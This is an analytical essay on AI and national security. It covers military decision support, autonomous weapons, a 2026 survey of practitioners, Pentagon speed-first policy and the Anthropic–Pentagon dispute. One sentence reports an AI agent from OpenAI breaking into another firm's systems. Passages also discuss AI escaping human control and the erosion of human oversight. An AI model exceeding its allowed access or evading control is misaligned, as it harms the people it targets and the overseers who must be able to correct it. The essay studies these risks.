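# Long-term national security challenges of AI beyond cyberattacks and disinformation

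## What the long-term problems are and how they differ from cyberattacks and disinformation

Governments are coming to depend on artificial intelligence (AI) to find out what is happening, decide what to do and use force, which creates four long-term problems for national security. AI can combine and produce more information than the people relying on it can check (knowledge scale). Users, and often developers, cannot explain why the software gave a particular output (opacity). Machines make decisions that officials and commanders used to make, or in practice settle them before a person approves them (delegated authority). Some weapons can kill without a person choosing the target (lethal autonomy).

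These problems are long-term in that defeating a particular adversary or fixing a particular software flaw would not remove any of them. They have already begun. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment noted that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026).

### Threats that have an attacker

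Writing on AI and security has often started with cyberattacks and propaganda. The Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), an early survey of the field, covered both before it discussed battlefield systems that react at machine speed without human approval.

Cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term threats because a government can already identify the attackers, the harm they do and who is responsible for responding. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, US Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told the Senate that the cyber attackers were China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups. She also estimated some of the harm, saying that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. AI speeds up such attacks. Gabbard said that in August 2025 attackers used an AI tool to extort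 governments, health services and religious institutions.

The United States has been closing or shrinking the offices that counter foreign disinformation. Defense One (2025) reported that by April 2025 the State Department had shut its office for countering foreign influence campaigns and the White House had put election-security staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA on leave, though CISA itself survived. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard later announced that she would shrink the intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, which the Alliance for Securing Democracy described as the last federal body dedicated to the subject. These were political choices about who should handle a problem that was already well defined.

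When Gabbard discussed AI in general, she named China as the most capable competitor but did not tie the danger she described to any particular actor. She said people had to remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that might act against American interests on their own.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, where somebody intends the harm, includes cyberattacks and manipulation. Malfunctions include unreliable software and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are harms that come from the way AI changes people's habits and organisations. The report's glossary includes "passive loss of control", in which a society relies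 on AI so heavily for its decisions that human control weakens even though no AI system has escaped it. The four long-term problems are mostly malfunctions and systemic risks, and they can arise without an attacker.

Some long-term problems have no attacker, which limits the possible remedies. A ministry can expel an intruder from its network and close the hole, but it has nobody to expel when its analysts rely on summaries too large to check. The software may be doing what the ministry bought it to do. Uncertainty about AI can also be dangerous without an attack. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cyber policy specialist Adam Segal argued that governments unsure who is winning in AI may act rashly if they think they have a brief chance to stop a rival.

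### Basic concepts

A model is a trained AI program, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. It learns its behaviour from data instead of having programmers write it line by line. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps by itself, using software tools. Developers released agents at a sharply rising pace in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

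A decision-support system sorts data, ranks options or proposes targets for a person to approve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define the military kind by six functions:

- taking in data of every sort and organising it into a knowledge base
- generating information suited to each user's role
- letting users build their own displays and reports
- automating steps that carry out a decision
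- sharing the knowledge base with other authorised users
- exchanging data directly with existing military systems

The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing in 2020. By 2022, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison spans nineteen years, so AI may not account for the whole reduction. Still, by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for the system.

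An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though governments dispute the exact definition. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their approval before each action, and "on the loop" if they watch the machine and can stop it. Weapons that fire by themselves predate today's AI. Since the 1980s, the US air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch on that mode.

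Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to future systems that would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence refers to those that would far exceed people.

### One warning, from sensor to strike

A hypothetical example shows where each problem arises. A state receives signs that a rival's mobile missile units are leaving their bases, and it must decide by morning what to do.

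In the first stage, sensing, satellites and drones might return 9,000 images overnight, and a model marks those that seem to show launch vehicles. At two minutes per image, a person would need 300 hours to check them all. Ten analysts with four hours before the morning briefing could check 1,200, or about 13 percent. The problem of knowledge scale therefore arises before anyone makes a decision. The analysts could look only at the images the model marked, but then they would catch its false alarms without finding the launch vehicles it missed.

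Another model then analyzes the marked images together with radio intercepts, fuel deliveries and records of past exercises. It drafts an assessment that puts the chance that the units are preparing to fire at 70 percent and the chance that this is an exercise at 30 percent. Intelligence agencies have begun to automate this kind of work. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA has used AI to produce its first intelligence report with no human involvement. However, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a think tank's account of remarks by the CIA's deputy director, describes the agency's first such report as only "AI-assisted", so it is unclear how much people contributed.

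The model's opacity matters when an officer asks why the figure is 70 percent and not 40. Training sets a vast number of numerical values inside the model, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular estimate. The model can write an explanation on request, but the explanation is itself an output and may not match the calculation that produced the figure.

The decision-support system then recommends a response. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how such software could help senior commanders by highlighting unusual behaviour by an adversary, assessing the risk and suggesting ways to reduce or deter it. In the invented case, the system ranks three options: putting missile defences on alert, sending armed drones over the roads that the launchers would use, or striking the launchers at once. The list doesn't include telephoning the rival's defence ministry, perhaps because nothing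 in the system's data represents a telephone call. Delegated authority begins here, since a commander short of time will probably choose from the options on the screen.

She has eight minutes to approve or refuse. She is in the loop, since nothing happens without her approval, and she picks the drones. But she has had time to open only a few of the 9,000 images, she cannot see the reasons behind the 70 percent, and she did not draw up the options. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her even less likely to refuse.

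Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Both statements can be true even if humans have very little left to decide. Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, an essay from about 2018, anticipated this problem. The essay, whose author had overseen a Pentagon review of autonomy policy, argues that it is easy, and perhaps lazy, to say that humans will make the important decisions.

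Approval sets off automatic steps. Once a person approves, Maven already passes target information and firing orders to artillery units without anyone retyping them. In the invented case, the drones take off with permission to attack any launcher that raises its missile, while an operator watches, on the loop. When they drop behind a ridge, the radio link fails and the operator can no longer see them or call them back. A drone then classifies a vehicle as a launcher and destroys it without human supervision, making the last step an act of lethal autonomy.

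If the rival was holding a routine exercise, the two states may still be at war, even though nobody hacked a network or forged an image. The assessment was not even clearly wrong, since a 30 percent chance is not small. The problems also compound. If the analysts had no time to make a check, the commander cannot make it later in eight minutes.

A hostile state could aim for the same result. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that let anyone fabricate satellite imagery, and that within a day false pictures of fires at Iran's main oil terminal were circulating. Forged evidence does more damage when staff already have more evidence than they can check.

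### How practitioners rank the dangers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mainly report a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published in September 2026. They knew of no earlier public data on what national security professionals in particular think about advanced AI. IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Former under secretaries and retired generals took part, and nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Pentagon.

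| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries, 72%; automated disinformation, 51%; security flaws in AI systems, 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% |
| Top three concerns about AI in the military | AI speeding up decision cycles beyond human command ranked first, with 62% placing it in their top three |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
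| Uses of AI to rule out | Deciding to use nuclear weapons, 96%; killing without human authorisation, 56% |
| Arrival of AGI | Median best guess 2032 |
| Top three AI risks in nuclear weapons systems (optional section, 42 people) | Mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations, 62%; automation bias under time pressure, 62%; limited transparency, 52% |

When asked about national security as a whole, practitioners ranked misuse by an attacker first by a wide margin, for example through AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. But people ceding agency to AI, which requires no attacker, received as many votes as security flaws in the AI systems themselves. On the military question, those who answered the nuclear section worried most about failures that a state could also bring on itself. These were the failures in the invented case, a mistaken assessment and a commander too rushed to question it.

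Knowledge scale gets less attention. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 87 percent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6 percent ranked this ability among their top three threats. The institute suggests that a shortage of technical expertise may explain the gap. A simpler explanation could be that respondents took the danger seriously but considered other threats more serious.

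The median probability that respondents gave for AI escaping human control was 33 percent, meaning that half gave that figure or higher and half gave that figure or lower. The press release wrongly reports that 33 percent of respondents expected this outcome. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records Tkeshelashvili's remark at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" of such an outcome, but the median does not support that claim. Answers clustered towards both ends of the range, so the median describes a divided group and not a shared estimate.

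The survey has other limits. IST recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who already regard AI as important. Of the respondents, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

The funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed a catastrophic loss of control among the project's themes, before work on the questionnaire had begun. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, but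 a sponsor's interests can still affect which questions a survey includes.

Many people also skipped questions or declined to give a number. IST's most striking headline is that a majority of experts put the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050 at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. The majority was 61 percent of those 56, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of the sample.

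IST closed the survey just before the news that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into another firm's systems, and respondents might have answered differently a month later. The survey is good evidence of what a well-placed and self-selected group of Americans believed in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of how likely any of these events is, because long service in government does not make someone a good forecaster of AI.

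Of the respondents, 38 percent wanted a balance between speed and safety in developing AI, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. The wider debate has four main positions. The adoption view is that adopting AI too slowly is more dangerous for a country than adopting it with flaws. The restraint view is that people must keep making the gravest decisions, above all those to kill and to use nuclear weapons, however capable the machines become. The AI-threat view is that very capable AI will become a danger in its own right, one that its makers may be unable to control. The institutional view is that procurement rules, training, data and military habit will determine how much difference AI makes, and that forecasts based on the technology alone will be misleading.

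## The view that adopting AI too slowly is the greater danger

People who think slow adoption is the greater danger accept that AI makes mistakes. They argue that a country that waits for better software may first face it in the hands of an opponent that has meanwhile learned to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department used too little AI in the past and must now spread it across its whole workforce.

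Supporters mainly argue that the side that decides faster wins, that rivals will delegate decisions to machines whatever the United States does, and that accurate machines may kill fewer civilians than tired and frightened people.

### The speed argument

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argued for speed in a three-part series published in 2024. The second article, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, starts from the growing number of sensors, autonomous systems and networks in war, which increase the number of decisions needed in battle and shorten the time for each. A slow decision holds up every machine waiting for it and rests on information that is going out of date. In the invented missile warning, the commander had eight minutes, enough time for a launcher driving at 45 kilometres an hour to cover six kilometres. In ten seconds, it would cover only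 125 metres.

Hill and Gerras argue that keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve the problem, because an officer with too many decisions to make will find a way to clear the backlog. She may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny, or change the settings so that the software handles more by itself. The software then makes the decisions while the army still believes that a person does. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall still allowed for people to supervise the AI.

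The argument works best for narrow choices that cannot wait, such as whether to intercept an incoming missile. Hill and Gerras support it with psychology and testimony from Israeli officers, but not with trials that compare forces with and without a person in the loop. The argument has little bearing on decisions that can wait an hour without much harm.

### Speed as US policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted the speed argument in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which he signed on 9 January 2026. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

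Hegseth ordered staff to:

- deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a main criterion for buying them
- set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law
- write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, so that vendors cannot forbid lawful military uses
- start seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration within six months

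One of the projects, Agent Network, develops agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial models. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil's daily users rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. It also reports that the Navy has copied the sentence on imperfect alignment into its own strategy.

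Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance between them can't be the same for every use. An agent could kill people by misreading an order to strike, whereas a chatbot that misreads a request for a travel form only wastes a few minutes. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. This slightly overstates the case, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but the public text sets targets for speed and none for the software's error rate.

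President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Within 90 days, officials had to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a plan for secure computing facilities and a test range, and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Within 120 days, they had to speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors, standardise methods for testing them, begin sharing data and models between agencies, and create a training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts.

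Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

Outside readers disagree about whether the memorandum makes US policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, argues that it does. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, argues the opposite and calls the memorandum's language on rights "lip service". The text partly supports both readings. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but nothing in the public text requires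 a person to approve each use of force. Trump's order to standardise testing is also in tension with the January strategy, in which Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where staff must clear away "blockers".

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command normally directs forces in operations, while the Army, Navy and other services equip and train them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that this one would have "service-like authorities", so that the people who fight with drones could also buy and modify them. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the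 superiority of any one type of drone.

The plan grew quickly. In April Hegseth had told Congress he would create only a subordinate command, according to DefenseScoop. That month US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own smaller body under the same name (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By June a Senate committee's draft defence bill included a robot warfare command led by a four-star general (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

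In early December the command was still only a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the project's leaders promised to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. Congress has yet to pass the necessary law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it does not. The start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

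Hegseth's case for the command is about how fast an army learns, while Hill and Gerras are concerned with how fast it makes decisions in battle. An army can improve its drones every week and still have a person approve every strike. Evidence from Ukraine that rapid adaptation wins battles therefore does not show that armies must remove people from decisions to strike.

### Rivals and "empowered military AI"

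In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that the United States should lead in developing "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under great uncertainty. They separate two objections that people often confuse, "we should not do it" and "we cannot do it". They argue that the wish to keep machines from making life-and-death choices is a moral position and does not show how well machines could make them.

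The distinction is sound, but it applies in both directions. Even if a machine outperformed every general, that would not settle whether an army should let it decide whom to kill. Hill and Gerras answer that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping people from developing terrible weapons, and that governments do better at controlling weapons once both sides have them. That record is a reason to expect rivals to go ahead, but it does not by itself justify giving up one's own moral limits.

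They give three reasons why Russia and China will delegate. Both have shrinking working-age populations and so fewer potential soldiers. Authoritarian rulers fear coups, and machines make them less dependent on officers who might turn on them. Both countries also fear falling behind the United States, and that fear would probably outweigh any reluctance to let machines kill. Trump's memorandum also asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but its public text gives no evidence for this.

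Even if rivals will delegate, concluding that the United States must do so requires two more assumptions: that delegation brings a net advantage after accounting for the machines' errors, and that the two sides cannot restrain each other. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these assumptions. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for state A.

| Assumption | Neither delegates | Only A delegates | Only B delegates | Both delegate | A's best choice |
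|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation always pays | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Delegate |
| Delegation pays only against a rival that delegates | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Match B |
| Errors cost more than speed gains | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Hold back |

The rivalry argument assumes the first row, where A does better by delegating whether or not B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. If B reasons the same way, both get 2, although both would have had 3 if neither had delegated. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement that each could verify. In the second row, A can hold back as long as it is confident enough that B is doing the same. In the third row, A should hold back even if B delegates, and let B suffer from its own errors.

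There is little evidence on which row is closest to reality. Military Strategy Magazine describes Army War College experiments with staff officers, which found that language models lacked dependable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Models are improving fast, so these weaknesses may not last, and other software can make up for some of them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* casts doubt on the idea that the first state to dominate AI gains much by being first, and compares AI with electricity and the railways, whose value lay in their many uses.

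The motives that Hill and Gerras attribute to rivals also weaken the inference. If a ruler automates his army because he distrusts his generals, his choice is little evidence that the machines fight better, and a country that trusts its officers does not share his reason. But if a rival automates because it is short of recruits, it could gain forces it would otherwise lack.

They expect arms control to fail to stop these systems but think it could still prevent a costly arms race if the United States negotiates from strength. They also want AI to succeed against human experts in realistic simulated battles before anyone relies on it, so their case is stronger for research than for deployment. However, their confidence in such AI will be hard to refute, because they would require an effort that they guess would take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more before conceding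 that it cannot beat the best people.

### The precision argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10 percent reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 percent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

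Arkin argues that if robots were better than soldiers at sparing civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them, even though they would still make mistakes. A robot need not feel anger or fear, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors and combine their data faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin links to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report abuses.

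The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it is wrong to let machines choose targets, but in *Robots and Respect* he grants that the case for doing so is stronger in some restricted settings than critics admit.

Arkin's evidence shows that soldiers commit abuses, but not how many civilian deaths come from abuse rather than from honest mistakes, such as misidentifying a building, which machines can also make. Total deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If 100 strikes by people kill 40 civilians, machines that halve the deaths per strike but make 300 strikes possible would kill 60.

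Arkin also sets conditions that are hard to reconcile with a race to deploy autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wrote that machines could reach this standard, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until they met international standards. He opposed an outright ban as premature and probably unenforceable. His later article, *Counterpoint*, would limit such weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter. His argument favours patient research and offers little support for fielding a weapon before testing has shown that it spares civilians.

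### Whether speed displaces judgement

The main objection to this view is that speed leaves no time for judgement. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), Ved Shinde accepts that Maven has sped up US targeting in the Persian Gulf, but argues that deterrence depends on people's ability to see a crisis as the opponent sees it and to step back. Some soldiers share the worry. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, warned that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". In the hypothetical missile warning, a faster system would have presented the same three options sooner, still without the option of telephoning the rival.

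Hill and Gerras reply that human judgement in war is worse than people assume. In *Meat Versus Machines*, the first article of their series, they use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and prompt, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of these conditions, and it kills many of the people who might have learned from their mistakes. Supporters can add that fast software may give people more time to think. If a model sorts 9,000 images in minutes, the commander could spend the rest of the night working out what the rival intends.

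The reply is convincing for decisions that recur often, such as intercepting drones, because developers can compare people and machines over thousands of cases. It is much weaker for a decision such as whether to strike a nuclear-armed state, because so few cases exist that machines would also lack the practice and feedback that Kahneman says experts need. Commanders also may not get to spend the time that software saves on thinking. Hegseth told his staff to measure how quickly each project completes its operational cycle, which rewards them for acting sooner.

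Better machine judgement would create a further difficulty. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a machine's plan when, based on all her training, she expects it to fail. If she rejects such plans, she loses the benefit of the machine's better judgement, but if she accepts them, she gives up her own judgement on the decisions where she and the machine disagree most.

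## The view that people must keep the gravest decisions

People who hold the restraint view would leave such a decision with the commander, at least where it concerns killing or nuclear weapons. Most of them accept AI for sorting images, drafting plans and shooting down missiles. Their reasons for leaving other decisions to people differ, and some would no longer apply if machines became better than soldiers.

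### Who holds the view

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked governments in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, area and time of operation. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported the same year, was much more permissive. It accepted autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

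In September 2026, an American and a Chinese researcher proposed limits on their countries' use of military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes both proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, because the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

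Jiang has reason to worry about wording. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how. The phrase "in the loop" also describes the rushed commander in the hypothetical missile warning.

### The legal argument

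The laws of war set three main requirements for an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify their targets, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Supporters of the legal argument think that all three call for human judgement. A machine may be able to count the people in a courtyard, but no instrument can measure how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a bridge. The main treaty on the subject also places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which lawyers usually take to mean people.

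The best reply is that a commander can make the judgement before the weapon takes off. NSCAI argued that the weapon acts on human directions about proportionality, and that the moral weighing remains the commander's responsibility. This works well for a drone sent to destroy one launcher in an empty field. But if the drone searches 400 square kilometres for six hours, the commander has approved a type of attack in places she has never seen, and a school bus may arrive hours after she made that judgement. The legal argument therefore supports limits on time and area better than it supports a complete ban.

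The argument about distinction would weaken if machines outperformed soldiers, because testers can check whether a weapon identified its target correctly. The argument about proportionality would weaken much less. Reasonable commanders disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so it would be hard to establish that a machine had judged this better than they do. Governments could, however, change the law.

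### The responsibility argument

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argues that an army can fight justly only if somebody is answerable for the deaths it causes, and that nobody is answerable when a machine picks the target. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and cannot foresee what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

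Real systems spread the decision even more widely than he imagined. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes "distributed agency", in which people and networked software in several places shape a targeting decision together.

NSCAI replied that a human can and should be accountable for the development, testing, use and behaviour of any autonomous weapon, through the same chain of command as for other weapons. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it picks the wrong target once in a thousand attacks accepts that risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss their targets.

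The reply deals with reckless commanders but not with the harder case in which nobody was reckless. A weapon can pass its trials, and an officer can use it exactly as instructed, and it can still kill a family. Soldiers who make honest mistakes often go unpunished too, so the gap in accountability is not entirely new, but an investigator can at least ask a soldier what he saw.

The responsibility argument still applies even if a machine outperforms soldiers, and in one way it becomes stronger, because the more reliable a weapon is, the harder it is to blame anyone for trusting it. Governments could narrow this gap in responsibility by naming in advance an officer who must answer for each weapon, and by compensating victims without requiring proof of fault. Compensation seems fairer, because punishing an officer for an error she could not have prevented is the kind of injustice Sparrow objects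 to.

### The dignity argument

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued that letting machines decide whom to kill may be inherently wrong even if they can obey the laws of war. A machine does not understand what death is. It responds to a pattern in its data and cannot choose to show mercy. This objection would apply equally to a machine that never hit the wrong person.

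The best reply to the dignity principle is that war already kills people without regard for their dignity. No one considers a landmine's victim before it explodes, and soldiers at close range sometimes kill out of hatred. People in a war zone may also care more about surviving than about who or what makes the decision. Supporters of the precision argument hope that machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If machines killed 20 civilians where soldiers would have killed 40, following the dignity principle would mean 20 more civilian deaths.

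Supporters can accept that drawback, just as many people rule out torture even where it might save lives. They still need to explain why a machine that selects a person offends dignity more than a shell that lands on someone by chance. The most likely explanation is that the machine, unlike the shell, selects a person, and does so by classification instead of a judgement about a particular human being. This is a moral conviction that testing the weapons cannot confirm or refute. It also gives no reason to object to weapons that attack missiles or empty vehicles.

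### The prudential argument

The last argument is that people can stop a mistake before it spreads. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns of unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weakening human oversight. Even weapons that work as designed could leave people unable to step in. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars had written of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for people to follow and armies have to hand control to machines.

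Human supervision can help even when machines are more accurate than people. Suppose an army makes 500 strikes a day. Soldiers choose the wrong target 2 percent of the time, at random, which comes to ten wrong strikes a day. Drones average only 1 percent, or five wrong strikes a day, but all their errors fall on one day in a hundred, when they mistake a new model of civilian truck for a target and all 500 strikes are wrong. If the strikes are spread evenly over ten hours and a supervisor halts them after the first hour, the bad day has 50 wrong strikes and the average falls to one every two days.

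The supervisor has to notice the pattern, though, and the machines have to act slowly enough for her to intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent cases. The launcher in the missile warning would cover only about 60 metres in that time, so the delay would often do little harm. But an analyst in that example needed two minutes to check one image, so five seconds might only be enough to stop an obvious mistake.

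Better software could undermine the prudential argument by making fewer mistakes and by catching other machines' mistakes sooner than a person would. The argument would still hold as long as people notice failures that the software misses, but automation bias makes that less likely.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The restraint and adoption views clashed most openly in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited those two uses but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations.

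In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. This is a version of the prudential argument, and a better model could remove the objection. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

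Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

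Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, had sought an approval role in operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the "approval role" claim came from a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports connected this with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

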